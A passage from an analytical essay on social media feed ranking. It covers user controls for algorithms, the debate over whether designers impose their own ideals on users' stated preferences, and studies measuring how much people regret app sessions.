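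Instagram has a similar feature. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the company first tested it on Reels in October 2025, and users start from a list of topics that Instagram has filled in from their activity. In an explanation reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says that its system stores content as positions in a space of numbers, where a photo of an actor's outfit lies close to his stylist's video about menswear. A language model can now label that cluster "men's fashion", which gives users a topic they can delete. Correcting the platform's guesses takes less effort than writing a description from scratch, though users have to add any interests it has missed.

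Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a marketing company's guide, says that Facebook interprets these written requests alongside viewing and engagement, and that the announcement gave no formula for weighting them. A request could therefore transform the feed or barely affect it.

### Asking for less and watching anyway

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with what they do next. He gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness.

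Suppose a woman tells her feed to show less celebrity gossip. In this invented example, a gossip video had been scoring 0.60 and its nearest rival 0.50. The system deducts 0.20 for her request, which puts the gossip video below its rival. A few gossip videos still get through, and each one she watches raises the score of the next by 0.02. After she watches five, the scores are level. After the sixth, gossip ranks first again, and her request has lapsed without anyone deciding that it should.

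Her viewing may not contradict the request, because she asked for less gossip, not none. Suppose the feed used to show her ten gossip videos a day and she watched six. Now it shows three and she watches them all. Her gossip viewing has halved, as she wanted, but the share of those videos she watches has risen from 60% to 100%. A model that predicts the chance of watching will therefore score gossip higher for her than before.

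A platform can settle the conflict in several ways:

| Rule | What happens to her request | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the request against her behaviour | It fades as she watches | Viewing still shows what she wants after she has said otherwise |
| Follow the latest signal | It ends with the next gossip video she finishes | Watching means she has changed her mind |
| Follow the request for a fixed time | It holds, then ends whatever she does | The wish concerns a passing situation |
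| Follow the request until she withdraws it | It holds however much she watches | She will say so if she changes her mind |
| Ask her when the two conflict | It depends on her answer | She knows why she watched and doesn't mind the question |

Facebook's new controls use the first rule. Threads, Meta's text-based network, applies users' requests to its algorithm for a fixed time, as the title of PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* indicates. Three days is about right for Meta's examples, which are wanting more posts during a live basketball game and avoiding talk of a television show one hasn't watched yet. But someone trying to give up gambling would have to repeat a request for fewer gambling posts about 120 times a year. Meta had already told users that the "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons it introduced for Reels would change a video's ranking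 score "temporarily", Social Media Today reported.

Trattner wants a pause or a removal to last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. He would let a softer "show less" request adapt to behaviour, as long as the platform explains what "show less" means. He also wants users to have a way to limit the scope of a request, so someone can keep following a local newspaper while seeing fewer disaster videos from strangers.

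The case for this rule is strongest for exclusions. The woman asked for less gossip because she expected to watch it if it appeared, so her watching it is poor evidence that she has changed her mind. A binding request also saves her from having to refuse gossip repeatedly, which users in Shirali's model must do to teach an algorithm what they want. People do forget their old settings, as defenders of behavioural ranking can fairly reply, but a reminder every few months would solve most of that problem.

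The rule depends on how the software defines gossip. If the definition is too narrow, she will see gossip in her feed and can complain, but she won't know if an overly broad definition hides an interview she would have loved. Trattner therefore wants the interface to show how it has interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

Requests for more of something need a different rule. If a user asks for documentaries and skips every one, a feed that keeps showing them fills space with videos she won't watch, and she may leave. Her skips are a good reason to show fewer documentaries or ask her what went wrong, though they don't prove that she never wanted them.

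Outsiders can't easily tell how well existing controls work. Two participants in the *Bonsai* study, one using Twitter and the other Bluesky, complained that asking for less of something had no effect. A third said that "not interested" worked well on Twitter but that muting 30 keywords had failed to keep politics out of Bluesky. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often compared with a suitable baseline.

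European law doesn't yet require platforms to pass such a test. According to Trattner, the Digital Services Act requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

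### Who uses the controls

The most common objection is that hardly anyone uses such controls, as platform staff at the 2024 workshop had found. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that Attie, Bluesky's app for building feeds from written prompts and users' activity across the web, got a cool reception even on Bluesky.

One reply is that the controls are badly designed. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, call usability a major barrier and put their controls inside the Bluesky feed, so people can adjust it as they browse. Their user study suggests that this increases people's sense of agency. But people can feel in control of a feed that hardly responds to them. *Bonsai* warns of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to seldom-used settings without changing how it ranks posts.

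Counting how often people use a control also understates its influence, because one instruction can affect thousands of later posts. In *Bonsai*, the three participants who regenerated their feeds most often, between 9 and 16 times, loaded them 31 to 90 times a week. The three heaviest users loaded theirs 178 to 264 times a week and had regenerated them only two to five times. A sample of fifteen is too small to establish a pattern, but a user who rarely changes the settings may be content with them.

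Most people could also use a feed someone else built. Graze, a company that makes feed-building tools, advertises 6,500 feeds and 13 million users on its website, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, or about 2,000 users per feed. Someone who picks a birdwatcher's feed states a preference with one tap but leaves the details to the birdwatcher, which is closer to choosing a magazine than to setting the ranking directly.

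Letting users set the ranking doesn't help people who never change the settings. On MySky, they get an equal mix of engagement and constructiveness because its makers chose that default, and DiResta and Kramer themselves stress that defaults are powerful. A platform could copy the settings of people who do choose, but those people are probably unusual. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults. For most users, then, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give behaviour, survey answers and other measures of quality.

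### Knowing what to ask for

People also can't always foresee what they will value. One *Bonsai* participant asked for new accounts and then found the result overwhelming because every post came from a stranger. Another built a feed like her existing one, noticed that she engaged most with posts from accounts she already followed, and went back to her original feed. A third found it very hard to describe his sense of humour.

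Supporters reply that users can revise their instructions. The value sliders, for example, reorder the feed as the user moves them, so she can react to real posts instead of imagining them. Several *Bonsai* participants also wanted to correct the feed in conversation or point to examples of posts they liked. Both would help people who recognise what they want only when they see it. But if users give examples, the system must again infer what they want.

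Writing a preference down can also change it. One participant wanted to see less about a war that was harming their mental health, but felt wrong writing this down when the people living through the war couldn't ignore it. Another said that any feed creates an echo chamber but that it "just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Either might have scrolled past the same posts without hesitating. Their hesitation could mean that the instruction doesn't match what they want, or that writing it made them consider something they had been avoiding.

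Finally, users can only choose among the options that designers give them. MySky has a slider for constructive posts but none for funny ones, and the list of 19 values doesn't include humour. Stray describes a good algorithm as controllable, transparent, informative, trustworthy and constructive, "and more", which is a list of his project's values. The project's makers don't claim neutrality, and a user who dislikes the constructiveness score can turn it down, but she can't replace it with her own. A text box removes that limit in principle, but when she asks for less outrage, a language model still classifies posts using a definition of outrage that came from somebody else.

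## The objection that designers substitute their own ideals

On MySky, users who never move a slider get an equal mix of engagement and constructiveness because the designers chose that default. Critics think something similar happens in every feed built on what users say they want. The designer intends to follow users' ideals but has to decide how to identify them, and the feed partly reflects the designer's own view of how people should spend their time.

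### How a designer shapes a user's ideal

A woman who packs parcels on the night shift might say she would ideally read world news, but open the app at seven in the morning to unwind and mostly watch comedy. Anyone building a feed for her has to choose what to ask her, when to ask, how much weight to give her answer, and how to judge whether the feed has succeeded.

Suppose a comedy clip and a news report compete for the top slot, with engagement scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The platform adds w times her predicted answer to each score. In this invented example, she answers honestly every time:

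| Question, and when she answers it | News report | Comedy clip | News leads if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it worth your time? (after a shift) | 0.3 | 0.8 | Never |
| Was it worth your time? (on a day off) | 0.7 | 0.6 | Above 3 |
| Would it be in your ideal feed? (after a shift) | 0.7 | 0.4 | Above 1 |
| Would it be in your ideal feed? (on a day off) | 0.9 | 0.3 | Above 0.5 |

If a designer asks the user about her ideal feed on her day off and sets w at 0.75, the feed puts the news first. If a colleague asks the same question after the user's shift and sets the same weight, the feed puts the comedy first. Both designers can truthfully say that they used her own account of her ideal feed.

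The designer also chooses how to measure success. Say that after a month with more news she reads five reports a week instead of one, and tells the platform that the feed is closer to the one she would choose. But she opens the app on four mornings a week instead of six, and finds it less restful. Whether the new feed counts as a success depends on whether the designer measures how well it matches her ideal or how often she returns. A designer who sees a failure will probably change the question or the weight and try again, so the measure of success gradually shapes the other choices.

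There is experimental evidence that what people say they want later depends on when they are asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a study in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

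Computer scientists met a small version of the problem in the 1960s. Warren Teitelman argued that a computer should do what its users mean rather than what they type, and built systems that corrected their errors. Critics complained that these systems did "what Teitelman means", as Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) recall in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*

Most of their paper is a fictional meeting at a technology company whose executives need a metric for what users "really" want. One executive would combine engagement with occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to do at that moment, which would probably lead the system to show the night-shift worker comedy. Another would ask users to look back and rate how well each activity matched what their ideal self would do, which would probably lead it to show her news. A third would rely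 on users with more life experience, who might well tell her to put down her phone and sleep. Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric rests on assumptions about the good life, but they deny that this makes all metrics equally valid.

This part of the objection is hard to dispute, but it shows only that designers influence the result. To show that designers substitute their own ideals, a critic also has to show that their choices favour what they would like people to read. Users' answers limit how far designers can do this. Cunningham reported that platforms hoping surveys would justify showing less abuse were often disappointed. However, a determined designer could keep trying new questions until one produced the desired answer, and users would have no way of knowing.

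### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein addressed a similar worry in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, for instance by making one the default, without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They accept that nudging is paternalistic and use this standard to limit it. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives the example of a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination.

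Whether the standard gives a clear answer depends on what the person wanted beforehand:

| What the person wanted | Sunstein's example | The night-shift worker |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and his doctor's text messages remind him | She looks for world news but can't find it in her feed |
| A goal she lacks the self-control to reach | Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packets lead him to quit | She keeps trying to give up the comedy and failing |
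| Nothing definite | Mary is content with a cheap health plan if that is the default, and with an expensive one if that is | She would be content with either feed once she had it |

Luke and Ted both welcome the help, so it meets the standard. Mary, however, approves of whichever plan she gets. Sunstein acknowledges that in her case the standard only rules out plans she would dislike, and that choosing among the rest requires a direct inquiry into her welfare. Somebody then has to judge what is good for Mary, and critics expect designers to rely on their own ideals when they do.

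Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, argues that the problem is more fundamental. He discusses another of Sunstein's examples, a patient called Thomas whose decision about an operation depends on whether his doctor stresses the benefits or the risks. Sunstein expects Thomas to be happy with his decision either way. But Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had chosen differently. His judgement about what makes him better off depends on the context, so it can't determine the context in which he should choose.

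A designer could ask the night-shift worker which of her answers should count. If she says, both after a shift and on a day off, that she wants comedy after work and news at other times, the designer can follow her own judgement. But if she says after a shift that her tired self should decide, and on a day off that her rested self should, the designer can't settle the question by asking her again.

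Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had "any issue" of self-control. Sugden objects that "any issue" includes small ones, and that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. For example, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed time. Gamblers used it about 3,000 times a week, equivalent to 0.1% of users.

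That figure is less damaging to Sunstein's argument than it looks. Over a year, it would add up to nearly 6% of users if nobody used the button twice. The figure also leaves out people who would like to stop but can't bring themselves to press the button.

### The inner rational agent

A designer might try to work out what the night-shift worker would want if nothing interfered with her judgement. Behavioural economists do something similar when people make inconsistent choices. They treat some choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". They object that it assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology provides no basis for believing in one.

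To test the assumption, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has the intelligence of Einstein and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Removing Joe's mistakes might not reveal a hidden preference for fruit or cake, because he may not have one.

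The night-shift worker could be in the same position. Even if she had perfect self-control and knew how much she would learn from the news and how well the comedy would help her unwind, she might still have no settled view about how much of each to watch.

The wording of a question can expose the same gap. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Psychologists can explain the difference by people's dislike of losses, but that doesn't show which valuation is right. Similarly, users may give different answers when a survey asks what they would miss from their feed than when it asks what they would add.

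Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the critique has limits. If two companies sell identical electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, almost anyone would say she made a mistake. They also think it may be reasonable to model drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit as having two conflicting systems. A user who deletes an app every month and reinstalls it a week later might be comparable.

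For other users, the critique casts doubt on models in which a reflective system has stable preferences and an impulsive one interferes with them. Kleinberg and colleagues use such a model, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* relies on a similar division between reactive and reflective behaviour. Infante and colleagues point out that the reflective system probably evolved later than the faster one and may mainly support it, so there is little reason to assume that it can produce consistent preferences by itself. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues' results depend on each item having a definite value to the reflective system.

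This does little to support engagement ranking. If preferences depend on context, a click at seven in the morning shows only what the night-shift worker wanted then, from the posts in front of her. Khosrowi and Beck make the related complaint that recommender research in general relies on outdated economic theories that behavioural science has since contradicted.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. A designer could then ask for consistency among the night-shift worker's answers without claiming that a consistent chooser exists inside her. But consistency alone doesn't determine whether to trust the answers she gives when rested or those she gives when tired,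 since the designer could achieve it either way.

Infante and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that economists may simplify people's preferences as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really prefer. An economist who maps unemployment may likewise have to assign everyone a single home, although some people have two and others have none. This makes the data usable but doesn't show where those people really live. A platform that presented its survey model this way would avoid claiming to have found anyone's true self, but it would still have to decide how to simplify users' answers.

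### Why should the higher-order desire win?

Brown bases his case for the reflective self on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes desires to do something (first-order) from desires about one's own desires (second-order). An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug and also wants not to want it. For Brown, a person's second-order desires make up who she really is, even when she fails to act on them.

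Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page, describes his example of a psychologist treating addicts who might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Likewise, the night-shift worker may wish she were more curious about world affairs without wanting that curiosity to decide what she watches after work. If a survey asks what would be in her ideal feed, she may describe the person she would like to be, and the designer may treat her answer as an instruction.

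Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questioned why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. It is still a desire, so it may just be one more of those in conflict. The night-shift worker might wish she cared more about the news and also wish she could stop feeling guilty for not caring. Both wishes are about her own attitudes, but a different feed would suit each. Levine notes in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* that Frankfurt recognised that second-order desires can conflict with each other.

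Frankfurt later put more emphasis on whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. The philosopher Greenspan describes this as Frankfurt's way of stopping an endless series of desires about desires. The philosopher Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's concern shifted over the years from what makes a desire a person's own to an ideal of psychic health. This creates a problem for a platform that claims to favour no particular ideal, because wholeheartedness is itself an ideal. The platform can also learn little from a survey tap about whether a user is wholehearted.

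Even if the worker's second-order desire has authority over her other desires, that doesn't give a company the right to enforce it. A friend who knows she would like to give up comedy isn't entitled to take her phone away. To justify changing her feed, a designer needs her agreement to the change as well as evidence of her ideal.

### Is any feed neutral?

Designers can reply that engagement ranking also reflects a designer's choices. Thaler and Sunstein make this argument about a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever the director displays prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing customers. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food however she thinks will make customers best off.

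A feed also has to put something at the top. X's engineers chose to give a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, and a platform that ranks by time favours whoever posts most often. A random order would be more neutral but useless with thousands of posts to choose from. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a research synthesis led by Stray, argues that designers still have to make consequential choices about values when they combine users' preferences.

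This answers the complaint that stated-preference feeds introduce a designer's judgement into a system that had none, but it doesn't show that the new judgement is better than the old one. The motives also differ. An engineer who gives replies more weight to increase use doesn't claim to know what is good for the night-shift worker, but an engineer who promotes news for the worker's benefit does. The charge of paternalism therefore still applies mainly to the redesign, though the worker may prefer a company that steers her for her own good to one that steers her for revenue.

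The reply is also hard to reconcile with the standard that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues point out that the cafeteria argument depends on customers' choices changing with the display. If their considered judgements also change with the display, the director can't use those judgements to choose one. Designers face the same difficulty if they argue that feeds shape what people want and then ask people who have used those feeds for years what they would ideally see.

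### Learning ideals one person at a time

The pictures that helped Ted quit appear on every smoker's cigarette packs, but a feed can differ for every user, so its designer doesn't have to decide what everyone should read. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders learn each user's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. The paper opposes preventing recommenders from ever changing people's tastes, because people often consent to the change. For example, someone might ask a music service to teach her to like jazz.

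Learning each user's ideals separately addresses the complaint that a small group of designers imposes one idea of a good life on everybody. The night-shift worker could get comedy after work and news on her days off, while her neighbour gets the reverse. But the designer still chooses the question, the answer scale and the model for both. And because few people answer surveys, the system would still have to predict most users' ideals from other people's answers.

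One question may not be enough, even for people who answer it. *Compass* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from reflective preferences, which emerge as they keep thinking about their goals and how they want to spend their time. A platform that asks repeatedly can learn more about reflective preferences, but it gets more chances to influence them. Brown suggests, for instance, telling users that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and then asking whether they want more, so that they can see how the system has classified them. But the question may suggest an answer, and Sugden made the same point about Sunstein's phrase "Many people believe".

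### The freedom to refuse

A platform can also let users turn off a feed they don't like, which protects their freedom and can help designers find their mistakes. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) includes the complaint that people who design nudges have "no systematic way of detecting their own errors", because ordinary people are given no way to correct them. A platform would have a systematic way to detect such errors if it counted how many users turned off the feed and asked them why.

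But staying with a default is weak evidence of approval. In another of Sunstein's examples, George is content with cheap electricity from coal. His government then switches everyone to slightly more expensive wind power unless they opt out. George doesn't bother to opt out and says he likes the new arrangement. If he were using a redesigned feed and didn't leave it, the designer would learn very little about his ideals from that.

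A platform could learn more by randomly assigning users to start with either the old feed or the new one and making it equally easy to switch. If 20% left the old feed and 5% left the new one, that would be evidence for the redesign. If only 1% left either, the default would mostly determine which feed people used.

Someone who rejects one feed still gets another that somebody designed. Lyngs and colleagues would therefore let users choose how a system infers what they want, for example from their behaviour or from what they regret. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) goes further and calls for users to help design recommenders meant for social good, because these otherwise reflect the designers' view of social goals. Either approach could give the night-shift worker a say in which of her answers counts. However, most users probably wouldn't take part, and those who did would be choosing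 for the rest.

Research cited by Lyngs and colleagues found that people's support for a nudge depends on whether they agree with the vision of the good life behind it. If that is also true of feeds, much of the dispute depends on three questions of fact: whether users regret what engagement ranking gives them, whether they fare better under redesigned feeds, and whose ideals the redesigns reflect. Researchers have tested the second with a feed based on ideal preferences. The third arises because there is experimental evidence that people project their own ideals onto others.

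## What users regret watching and reading

If engagement ranking gives people things they don't want, they should often wish afterwards that they had done something else. Researchers have tested this by questioning people as they close an app or at the end of the day, and by offering them tools and money to stay off apps.

### Regret after a session

In *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues followed 29 Korean-speaking Android users, nearly all students, for a week. Their software tracked which feature of an app each person was using, such as Instagram's suggested posts or its direct messages. After some sessions, it showed a timeline of these features and prompted the person to tap any they regretted. In 26.5% of the 4,069 answers, people regretted at least part of the session, and in 10.6% they regretted all of it.

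| App | Sessions people answered about | Regretted wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 945 | 41.9% |
| Facebook | 603 | 33.2% |
| YouTube | 663 | 22.0% |
| KakaoTalk (mainly messaging) | 1,858 | 18.1% |

Because the software chose sessions to balance apps and session lengths, 26.5% isn't the share of all sessions that people regretted. Weighting each app by its real number of sessions gives about 25%, but long sessions are still overrepresented. Within each app, people regretted messaging, searching and posting less than looking through feeds and recommended videos.

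*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 adults in the United States. Software prompted participants to say why they had opened an app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, they reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. Across 3,946 app sessions, participants reported the most regret when they had opened an app with no specific goal, and the second most when they had opened one to browse social media.

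A language model then classified what people were doing in 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps. People regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts more than sessions spent mainly on posts from accounts they followed. Comments were about as regrettable as recommended posts. The link between recommended posts and regret remained after Guo and colleagues controlled for session length and the reason for opening the app, which is some of the best evidence that regret depends on what the ranking selects. But people may turn to recommended posts when they are already bored or putting off work, so the posts may not be the whole cause.

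Average regret was 2.87 for sessions in which people came to message someone and did only that, 3.02 when they came to message and drifted into browsing, and 3.95 when they came to browse. Drifting therefore added little regret. The median for the browsing sessions was 5, so people felt some regret about at least half of them.

In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann et al., 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, rated their regret about 1,445 app sessions just after closing the app. Regret averaged 3.46 on a seven-point scale. It was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61, from few sessions) and lowest for LinkedIn (1.70). About 80% of the variation was between sessions of the same person, which suggests that differences in regret don't mainly come from some people disapproving of their phones more than others.

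People regretted a session more when they said it had lasted longer than they intended. This reported overrun had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, compared with 0.20 for the session's actual length. The comparison favors the overrun, because people reported both it and their regret in the same survey, while the phone recorded the length. Someone annoyed with herself may exaggerate both answers. Regret was also about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 am, even after accounting for the longer sessions at those hours.

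Cho and colleagues explain such patterns with an economic theory that people regret a choice when the best alternative would have been worth more. For example, a student with an essay due may regret watching a funny video that a student waiting for a bus is glad to have seen.

### Time people would not have chosen in advance

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) examined both how people judge their phone use afterwards and what they choose beforehand. They analysed data from 1,933 American adults recruited in 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Asked about their smartphone use over the previous three weeks, 42% said it was the right amount, 0.5% said it was too little, and the rest said it was too much. Those who said it was too much would ideally have cut it by 34% on average. Across the whole sample, the average desired cut was about a fifth.

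Asking people in advance how long they want to spend on Facebook can show whether they use it because they like it or because they lack self-control. Usage records can't show this. Suppose two people each spend two hours a day on Facebook. If asked the evening before, one would choose two hours and the other ninety minutes, so only the second has a reason to limit the next day's use.

Allcott and colleagues therefore gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most users couldn't immediately lift a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits tight enough to matter and kept them into the final weeks of the twelve-week experiment. Time on the six tempting apps they studied (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers) fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits would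 have cut total app use by 53 minutes a day if people had stuck to them, but they often gave themselves extra time.

In a separate random draw, some participants received $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. Comparing the two results gives a rough price for temptation. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, which ignores habit, a person chooses

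hours of use = (T − p + γ) ÷ k

Here T is how much she values the first moments of use, p is the price of an hour, and k is how quickly further use loses its value. γ is temptation, the extra pull she feels only at the moment of use, and it is above zero for someone with a self-control problem. Someone who just likes Facebook has a high T.

The payment in effect raised p by $2.50, so 2.50 ÷ k equals 56 minutes. If the limits removed all temptation, γ ÷ k equals 22 minutes. Together, these equations give a γ of about $1, so temptation has the same effect as paying people a dollar for every hour they spend on these apps.

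Habit makes the effect larger. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes a day less. When Allcott and colleagues include habit, their model predicts that removing temptation would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe this as about a third of their participants' social media use.

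The 22-minute fall was measured directly in the experiment, but the 48-minute figure also depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The surveys walked people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. But the estimate also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes it too low, since people could still give in. Either way, most of these people acted without pay on their stated wish to use their phones less, so they weren't just giving researchers a respectable answer.

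Time that people regret spending may do them little harm. The people paid to cut their use by nearly an hour a day scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. Most of the gain came from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The limits covered whole apps, so the experiment can't show which posts people would have given up, or whether they would have set the same limits on a differently ranked feed.

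### Paying for everyone to leave

Some people would choose to use an app even on reflection, but still wish that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial reason to answer truthfully. There were more than 1,000 students, according to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026). A policy brief by The Hamilton Project gives the average amounts for four weeks of TikTok:

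| What the students were valuing | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Their own access | Would pay $55 |
| Their own access, when fewer others on campus use TikTok | Would pay $39 |
| Switching TikTok off for everyone on campus, themselves included | Would pay $24 |
| The same, with students who don't use TikTok included in the average | Would pay $43 |

These answers are consistent. If an average user values a campus without TikTok at $0, she values using TikTok along with everyone else at −$24, because she would pay $24 for everyone to quit. She values quitting alone at −$79, because she would pay $55 to keep her own access while the others keep theirs. She therefore prefers using TikTok to quitting alone, but she would most like everyone to quit, which she can't bring about by herself.

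The Hamilton Project reports that students most often said they used the platforms because they feared missing out, though some mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. The averages also hide differences between users. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter post about the 2024 version of the study, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users are worse off because of the platform.

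This isn't regret about particular videos. A better ranking might move the student from −24 to −14, but if it also made TikTok more central to campus life, she would lose even more by leaving on her own. A four-week break at one college, after which everyone returns, also differs from a world without TikTok.

### Content that people disown

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers 3,362 reports from July 2020 to May 2021. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

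The 71% figure is weak evidence against YouTube's recommendations. YouTube says they produce at least 70% of watch time, so volunteers would report about that share even if they reported videos without regard to source. The 40% difference is better evidence because it compares the rate of reports for each source. But people who search for a video have some idea of what they will get, so even a good recommender could have a higher rate of reports than search.

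Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Many of the examples it published are conspiracy theories, racist videos or sexual parodies of children's films. Someone who reports such a video may think that YouTube shouldn't show it to anybody, rather than regret the time she spent watching it. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't be recommended under them. Of the 37,380 people who installed the reporting tool, only 1,662 submitted reports. People who install and use a tool called RegretsReporter are unlikely to be typical viewers, so the reports can't be used to estimate how much of their YouTube viewing people regret.

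In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build their own news feed. Before the interviews, each person had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap between reactions and stated preferences if someone reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none.

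The study excluded the four people who showed no gap because its purpose was to learn how people explain the gap, rather than whether it exists. It therefore can't show how common such gaps are. Most people who took the screening test did show one, but half the posts in the test were low-quality and the instructions were to react instinctively, so a gap was easy to produce.

In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and named the values that should guide that person's feed. They then picked and ordered posts from a set of 15. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with an "engagement-maximizing" feed, which ranked the same posts by the reactions they had received on Facebook. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, the participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds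 did (p = 0.01).

An overlap below the random level means that participants tended to push down the posts that the engagement feed put at the top. This is a stronger result than in the study of value sliders on X, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. But the set-up contributed to it. The researchers deliberately included posts from untrustworthy, conspiratorial and hyper-partisan sources, and participants had just described an ideal feed aloud to a researcher. The engagement feed also wasn't personalised, which made it much cruder than a real one.

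Above all, the participants were judging what other people should read. Kim and colleagues had them choose for fictional users so that they would worry less about how their own tastes looked. Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about keeping people on the site, and the other two didn't know which news sources were reliable. The Twitter audit is a more direct test of what people want for themselves, because it covered users' own timelines.

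People's views about what should spread on social media are fairly consistent. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje et al., 2024) surveyed 511 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents thought that divisive, negative and false posts were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. Political views and social media use made little difference to these answers.

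The people who click on a kind of post may not be the same people who condemn it in surveys. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports that, among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them constructively. But a wider group of 856 Americans, when asked, preferred the constructive tweets if anything. A minority of partisans may have supplied most of the likes. They may have no regrets, while everyone else sees posts that other people's reactions have pushed up. In that case, giving less weight to the most active users could help more than asking each user about her ideals.

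### What regret can and cannot show

How much people regret depends partly on when researchers ask them. Cho and colleagues discarded any answer that took more than five minutes, because they wanted people's immediate reactions. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening, because they thought people needed time to compare what they had done with what they might have done. A man who laughed at videos all afternoon may have no regrets at 5 pm but plenty at 8 pm, when he sees how little work he has finished. His mood at 8 pm may also affect how he judges the whole day.

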